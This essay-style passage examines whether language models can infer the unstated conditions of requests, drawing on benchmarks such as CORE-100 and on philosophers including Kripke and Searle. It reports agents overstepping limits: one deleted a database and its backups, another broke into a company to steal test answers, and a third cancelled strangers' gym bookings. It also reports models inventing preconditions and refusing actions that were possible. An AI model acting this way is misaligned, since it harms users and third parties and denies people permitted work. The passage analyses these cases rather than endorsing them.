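One *Implicit Intelligence* scenario requires the agent to know that live captions don't support Swahili and that British English is the right substitute for a phone set to Kenya. Agents missed this in 88% of cases. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter acknowledge that the scenario may test knowledge of iPhones more than the ability to infer what a user wants.

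If models mostly fail to apply what they know, telling them to think about preconditions should help. It did in Wu and colleagues' test, where a general instruction to check feasibility first greatly increased the pass rates of both models tested. But every item in that benchmark describes an impossible task, so a model could also improve by becoming more likely to call any task impossible. Such instructions did very little on CORE-100, which would reveal that kind of change. Only one of 12 comparisons planned in advance, covering three instructions and four models, showed a reliable improvement, of about 4 points.

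The grading can also go wrong. In the study with the probes, Li and colleagues reported that models told to think about conditions applied them far too often where they weren't needed. A language model had graded those answers. The CORE-100 researchers, who include the same three people, later found that a grader told about the hidden condition marked 95 of 96 correct answers as wrong when the condition no longer applied. A grader without that information made no such mistakes. The earlier figures may therefore partly reflect the grader itself applying conditions where they weren't needed.

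### Invented preconditions

Besides missing a real precondition, a machine can refuse to act because of one that doesn't exist. *ProRAC* (Wu and Liu, November 2025) reports this second mistake from tests of GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3 on AI planning problems, such as stacking blocks or moving crates by truck. A typical question gives the starting situation and a series of actions, then asks whether the next action is possible or what the final situation will be.

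Wu and Liu's method has the model work through the actions one at a time, checking whether each action's preconditions hold and then writing out the situation that results. The prompt lists the preconditions and effects of every type of action, so the model doesn't have to supply any itself. The list is complete in these artificial settings, unlike in McCarthy's river-crossing puzzle.

The models still made two kinds of mistake about preconditions. Sometimes they failed to recognise that all the listed preconditions were met. At other times they added preconditions of their own and declared a possible action impossible, which GPT-4o-mini did most. Wu and Liu connect both mistakes to the qualification problem but don't report how often either occurred. All three models were old by the middle of 2026, so the study doesn't show how common these mistakes are now.

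The second mistake resembles the dunce's objection that the boat might have a leak. A model that invents preconditions has failed to apply a default, whereas one that tells someone to walk to the car wash has applied a default about short distances without noticing that this case is an exception. Making a model more cautious reduces errors of the car-wash kind but may increase the number of invented preconditions. The CORE-100 results show the same tension in newer models. All ten more often acted on a condition that didn't apply than missed one that did.

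### What the scoring leaves out

All these tests score only the conditions that somebody wrote down. In the AirPods scenario, an agent can change the volume, but none of the four criteria mentions it. An agent that met all four would pass even if it turned the podcast up to a painful level.

The user had the audio balance set to 0.85, perhaps because they hear better with one ear. Centring it makes sense while two people are sharing the audio, but the user may well want the old setting back afterwards. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter criticise agents in other scenarios for not restoring a user's settings, but the criteria for this one neither require agents to restore the balance after the podcast nor give them credit for doing so.

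These tests also leave out conditions that people disagree about. Of the 141 candidate pairs for CORE-100, the researchers excluded 24 for recorded reasons, and another 17 failed the last round of ratings. One excluded pair depended on whether household bleach is suitable for a swimming pool, and another on whether jewellers replace watch batteries. Excluding them was reasonable because a test needs right answers. But real requests also depend on disputed conditions, and a high score on CORE-100 doesn't show how a model would handle those.

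Researchers could find some of the missing conditions by showing the finished work to the person who asked for it and recording any objections. That person would still miss any mistake that the finished work doesn't reveal. For example, someone who asked for a steak couldn't tell from the steak itself that it was stolen.

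## Whether a language model shares the practices that requests rely on

A sceptic can accept that models score well on these tests and still doubt that they will get the next request right. People know what a request involves because they live among others who make such requests and complain when somebody gets one wrong. A language model has only read about it. Set out in steps, the argument is:

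1. Shared practice settles what a request leaves unstated.
2. Sharing a practice takes more than reproducing its patterns.
3. A language model only reproduces patterns.
4. So a language model has no reliable hold on the unstated conditions.

The premises imply only that the model doesn't share the practice. To conclude that it can't reliably tell what the practice requires, the sceptic must also assume that only those who share a practice can do so. That assumption is doubtful, since an anthropologist may be able to say exactly which gifts would insult a bride's family in some village, although the villagers would never hold her to the rule. The sceptic has to show that not sharing a practice makes a model worse at telling what the practice requires.

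### Wishes and genies

Raghavan and Schneier (2026), in *AIs as Modern Genies*, reach much the same conclusion as the sceptic. They write that King Midas could not list every restriction on his wish in advance, and neither can anyone who gives tasks to an AI agent. People get by because they understand the context that makes a request sensible, but for AI this is "not yet among its skills". They give three examples from 2026. An agent that ran into a problem during a routine task deleted a company's database and all its backups. An unreleased OpenAI model, given a hacking test, broke into another company to steal the answers. A third agent got someone into a full gym class by cancelling other people's reservations.

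These outcomes don't show whether the agents could tell which actions were off limits. The gym agent may have been unable to tell that it shouldn't cancel strangers' bookings, or it may have been able to tell and cancelled them anyway. Asking the same model beforehand whether a helper may cancel strangers' bookings would help distinguish these possibilities. "Not yet among its skills" is also too strong as a general claim about AI, since by July 2026 the best model on the CORE-100 pairs was about as selective as the human raters.

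A commenter on the essay, "A Nonny Bunny", proposed telling the AI not to do things no reasonable person would want. Like "serve the meal in the normal way", this instruction works only for a hearer who already knows what reasonable people want. It is therefore useless if the sceptic is right, but excellent advice otherwise.

### What practice settles

In their July 2026 essay *Why AI Needs a “Genie Coefficient”*, Raghavan and Schneier give the example of asking a friend to get coffee. The friend will pour a cup or buy one, and won't bring a bag of raw beans or snatch a cup from a stranger. The argument that shared practice settles what counts as getting coffee comes from Kripke, whose sceptic found nothing in a person's past sums to show that they meant addition. Barman, Naim and Asher (2026) apply his argument to language models in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using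 a Kripkean Challenge*. They attribute to Kripke the answer that a way of extending a word to new cases is correct because it survives a community's practice of correction. On that answer, raw beans would be wrong because people who ask for coffee would reject them.

But shared practice doesn't determine every unstated condition. A car has to be at the car wash because the water is there, and a boat with a hole in it sinks whatever people's customs are. A friend can follow the practice perfectly and still bring Italian coffee to someone who wanted Turkish. So the premise is plausible for what counts as getting coffee and for what a helper must not do along the way, but much less plausible for preconditions and personal tastes, which an outsider could learn as facts.

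### Outside the practice of correction

Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, argues that sharing a practice takes more than reproducing its patterns. A machine can produce correct sums without following the rule of addition, because following a rule means having a place among people who can evaluate what one does, correct it and ask for reasons. Fenoglio thinks that exchanges between people and models are one-sided. Only the humans enforce standards of correctness and are accountable for what follows, and a model's answer has no standing until a human takes it up.

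Fenoglio argues that no increase in capability would let a model take part in these practices, because the test for taking part is "positional", not behavioural. On this view, making a commitment means being in a position where others can challenge you, sanction you and withdraw their trust. Nothing a model does can put it in that position, though Fenoglio leaves open whether future institutions could put it there.

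*Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI* (2026) gives a reason to draw the line elsewhere. Its agents began without a language and learned through rewards to coordinate on a task. They came to use particular tokens consistently to convey their own states, without being given a rule for doing so. The paper argues that this meets Wittgenstein's criteria for a language game, since the use is regular, others can check it, and it belongs to a shared activity. Fenoglio argues that similar conventions among language models are stable patterns, which count as norms only if people take them up. But an agent that uses the wrong token receives less reward and changes its behavior, which is a kind of correction, although no one can ask the agent why it used that token.

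Fenoglio's criterion has a more serious weakness as support for the sceptic. If no behaviour could ever show that a model had joined a practice, then we can't predict anything about how a model will behave from the fact that it is outside the practice. It might supply every unstated condition of every restaurant order and still have no standing there. Fenoglio may well be right about who is to blame when an agent steals a steak from the next table, but the agent might still have been able to foresee the objection.

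One of Fenoglio's examples, "vibe coding", bears on what models can recognize. A person describes some software in ordinary language, reacts to what the model writes, and repeats. An experienced developer gets code that others can maintain, while a novice using the same model gets code that looks right but fails under inspection. Fenoglio infers that the developer's background knowledge explains the difference. That may be true of a given model, but it depends on what the model can do, and it could be false of one that asked the novice the right questions.

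### Fitting a rule and knowing it tacitly

The remaining premise is that a language model only reproduces patterns. Barman and colleagues compare a model's training text to the finite history of sums that fits both addition and Kripke's "quaddition". Success on further examples, even unfamiliar ones, only makes the history longer. The sceptic can also challenge the reply that training gives the network a disposition covering all new inputs, by asking what makes it a disposition to add rather than quadd.

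They also tested ten open models. In one test, they gave the model a procedure for adding two numbers digit by digit and asked it to write out every step. Qwen3-32B got 90 of 100 sums right with five-digit numbers but only 39 with 35-digit numbers, although the procedure was the same. Only 24 of the 90 correct five-digit sums came with a correct record of the steps.

This looks like fitting a pattern without following the rule, but a person who can already add might also ignore an awkward procedure and get the answer their own way. The models were much weaker than the strongest ones available when the paper appeared in October 2026. Addition is also an odd comparison for serving steak, because it has exactly one right answer however large the numbers are.

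Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, argues that there is something between following a written rule and merely fitting one. The philosopher Martin Davies described it in 1990 as tacit knowledge. A program with explicit knowledge stores a statement such as "Paris is the capital of France" and retrieves it when needed. A system merely conforms to a rule if its outputs match the rule, whatever happens inside. For example, a network that sorts pictures of cats and dogs may conform to a rule about pointy ears and equally to one about slitted pupils. A system has tacit knowledge of a rule if it doesn't store the rule as a statement, but the rule describes a structure inside it that guides what it does. Davies set three requirements:

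- Semantic description: the system's inputs and outputs stand for something.
- Causal systematicity: where several answers follow a common pattern, one mechanism inside the system helps to produce all of them.
- Syntactic structure: the inputs that belong to the pattern share a property that engages this mechanism.

A system that had memorised every question and answer separately would lack causal systematicity, even if it never made a mistake.

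Davies denied that ordinary neural networks could have tacit knowledge. They represent "coffee" slightly differently in "drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee", so the representations have no single property in common that could engage the same mechanism. Budding thinks it is too strict to require an identical property. A language model turns words into long lists of numbers, and words with similar meanings get similar lists. Budding argues that this similarity can be enough, because it leads the model to process similar inputs in similar ways.

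The evidence comes from an experiment by Kevin Meng and colleagues on GPT-J, an early language model. They changed some of its internal numbers to replace one fact with another, such as the Eiffel Tower being in Rome. The change usually carried over to paraphrases of the edited statement and mostly left unrelated answers alone. If the model had memorised each sentence separately, they would not have changed together. Budding calls the evidence preliminary. Some edits failed to spread or spread too far. Other researchers also found that edits elsewhere in the network worked about as well, so the experiment may not have located the mechanism.

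The same kind of experiment could work for the conditions on a meal, though these are more complicated than the location of a tower. Researchers could alter whatever leads a model to expect that a customer will eat the steak straight away. If its answers about concrete, pockets and delivery to the house all changed together, while its answers about the price stayed the same, the model would have tacit knowledge of a rule that nobody had listed for it. The experiment that copied internal numbers between prompts in Qwen3-14B is a step toward such a test. However, Davies's definition doesn't require the rule to be correct, so a model could have tacit knowledge of a rule that no restaurant follows.

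### Practices learned from text

Wallis (2026) proposes in *Communication, Vocalisation, and Language* that language models don't understand language but "*do* it". On this view, models pick up practices (recognisable sequences of activity) from text, rather than symbols that stand for things.

Wallis takes an example from Wittgenstein in which a bricklayer calls out "block!" or "slab!" and a child brings one. The child only needs to connect the sound "slab" with a way of carrying, not to know that it names a kind of object. After helping with enough towers, a child who has brought three blocks may pick up a pyramid before the bricklayer asks for it. The bricklayer may suppose that the child shares the aim of building a tower, when the child has only learned what usually comes next.

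In *LLMs and the Human Condition* (2024), Wallis explains a recorded conversation in a similar way. A boy tells his mother he is hungry, and she asks whether he did a good job of his geography homework, then tests him on the capital of Brazil before saying anything about food. The boy recognises the routine of checking homework, plays his part, and returns to the subject of food when he can, without having to work out what is in her mind. Wallis thinks that what people write down is mostly descriptions of such routines, and that a model learns them when it learns to continue text.

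The child in the building yard, however, connects the sound "slab" with their own lifting and carrying, whereas a text model has only descriptions of these activities. Wallis accepts that this difference matters and suggests that models have recommended glue on pizza because they have never tasted glue. That can't be the whole explanation, since a person who had never tasted glue would still know not to put it on pizza.

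A weaker claim is enough to answer the sceptic. According to Gvoždiak's *Pragmatics beyond humans* (2025), the philosopher Reto Gubelmann holds that a community's norms leave traces in the text it produces and that models can in principle learn them. In restaurant reviews, advice columns and court judgments, people often correct one another. Text can also carry traces of norms that people rarely state. Hardly anyone has complained in print about a steak in concrete, but thousands of texts describe steaks arriving on plates. Recanati's learner picked up such conditions in much the same way, from situations in which they had never failed. The sceptic's argument needs a clear distinction between reproducing patterns and grasping a practice, and there isn't one if the patterns in text include people's corrections.

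### What a trained network specifies

A trained network is a finite set of numbers with instructions for using them. It has no list of the conditions on serving a steak, yet it will answer a question about any of the indefinitely many ways of serving one. This doesn't refute the claim that no finite specification covers them all, because the answers may be wrong. A program that output "acceptable" for every way of serving a steak would also be finite and give an answer in every case.

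The answers have to be right. Let f(x) be the verdict that people who share a practice would give on x, a way of carrying out some request, and let m(x) be the network's verdict. Testing n cases can establish at most that

m(x₁) = f(x₁), m(x₂) = f(x₂), …, m(xₙ) = f(xₙ)

The network is a finite specification of the practice only if m(x) = f(x) for every x, and agreement on n cases doesn't guarantee agreement on the next. But a network that gets most everyday conditions right without a list does weaken the inference from "nobody could finish the list" to "nothing finite could replace it". That inference fails in arithmetic, as the example of the even numbers showed, and the network makes it look doubtful for ordering a steak dinner too.

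Searle also claims that some of what a hearer needs is not a representation. By his test, a representation must have conditions of satisfaction. A single number in a network has none, because nothing would make 0.37 true or false. All the numbers together enable the network to produce sentences, some of them false, but that ability is not itself true or false. Searle came to think of human memory in much the same way.

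Searle's account of a reflex brings the comparison closer. People driving on a bumpy road see it steadily because their eyes move to offset the movements of the head. Searle explains that fluid in the inner ear sets off nerve signals that reach the eye muscles. He finds no unconscious rule for moving the eyes, although the system can deal with an unlimited number of combinations of movements and adapts if the driver puts on magnifying spectacles. Standards of good and bad performance come from someone outside the mechanism who judges how well it works.

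The edited GPT-J is a harder case because it seems to contain something false, namely that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome. Searle could reply that the falsehood is in how people interpret the network's numbers, just as the rule was in how they described the reflex. He would also refuse to call the network's abilities a Background, because he thinks running a program doesn't give a machine a mind. Neither reply affects whether the network's answers about steak are right.

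Trained networks are therefore weak evidence against "no finite specification" and almost none against "not representable". Except perhaps for parts like the one that located the tower, their weights are not representations in the sense Searle meant when he denied that the Background consists of representations. They even support his view a little, because engineers got machines to supply everyday conditions by training an ability, while McCarthy's project of writing the knowledge down remained unfinished.

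### A story in Grandad's voice

Suppose a mother tells a language model, "Read the children a story in Grandad's voice." Grandad died recently, and the model has a synthetic voice made from recordings of him. Halfway through, the five-year-old asks the voice whether it misses her. The model could answer as Grandad, explain that he isn't there, or carry on with the story. The request doesn't settle which it should do, and families have not had such voices long enough to develop a usual way of using them.

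People would have slightly more to guide them here than with Searle's order to cut a mountain. They could compare the voice to an actor playing Father Christmas, or to an old recording. A model can make the same comparisons, and it might predict that "Yes, I miss you every day" would upset most parents. But people may not have reached a verdict on this case yet, so f may have no value for the model's prediction to match.

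A human mimic hired for the evening would be no better at predicting the verdict, but would be answerable for the choice. The mother could demand an explanation, and the mimic might apologise, lose the job, or defend the answer well enough to change her mind. If enough families had arguments like this, a practice would emerge that the mimics had helped to make.

Barman and colleagues draw a similar contrast. An ongoing practice holds a speaker to a rule, while a model at test time faces only "a frozen record of judgments about fixed cases". That describes a benchmark better than an evening with the children. The mother can tell the model that its answer was wrong, and it may well do better for the rest of the story. Its developer may also train the next version on complaints like hers. Fenoglio would say that people remain accountable throughout, which seems right under present arrangements,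 since the mother will complain to the company if the child is distressed.

Someone can be answerable for carrying out a request without being able to tell what it involves. A waiter on his first day is responsible for every plate he carries but may have little idea what the customers expect. Being answerable helps him learn because people complain to him, but someone who only overheard the complaints could learn just as much from them. A model that never received word of complaints would fall behind as habits changed, as would an anthropologist who stopped visiting the village she studied.

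The sceptic's conclusion therefore doesn't follow where a practice is settled, because there is a verdict to predict and plenty of evidence about it. The conclusion is true for Grandad's voice, but it is equally true of the mimic. The model or the mimic could ask the mother beforehand what to say if the children talk to Grandad, provided it occurs to them that this might happen.
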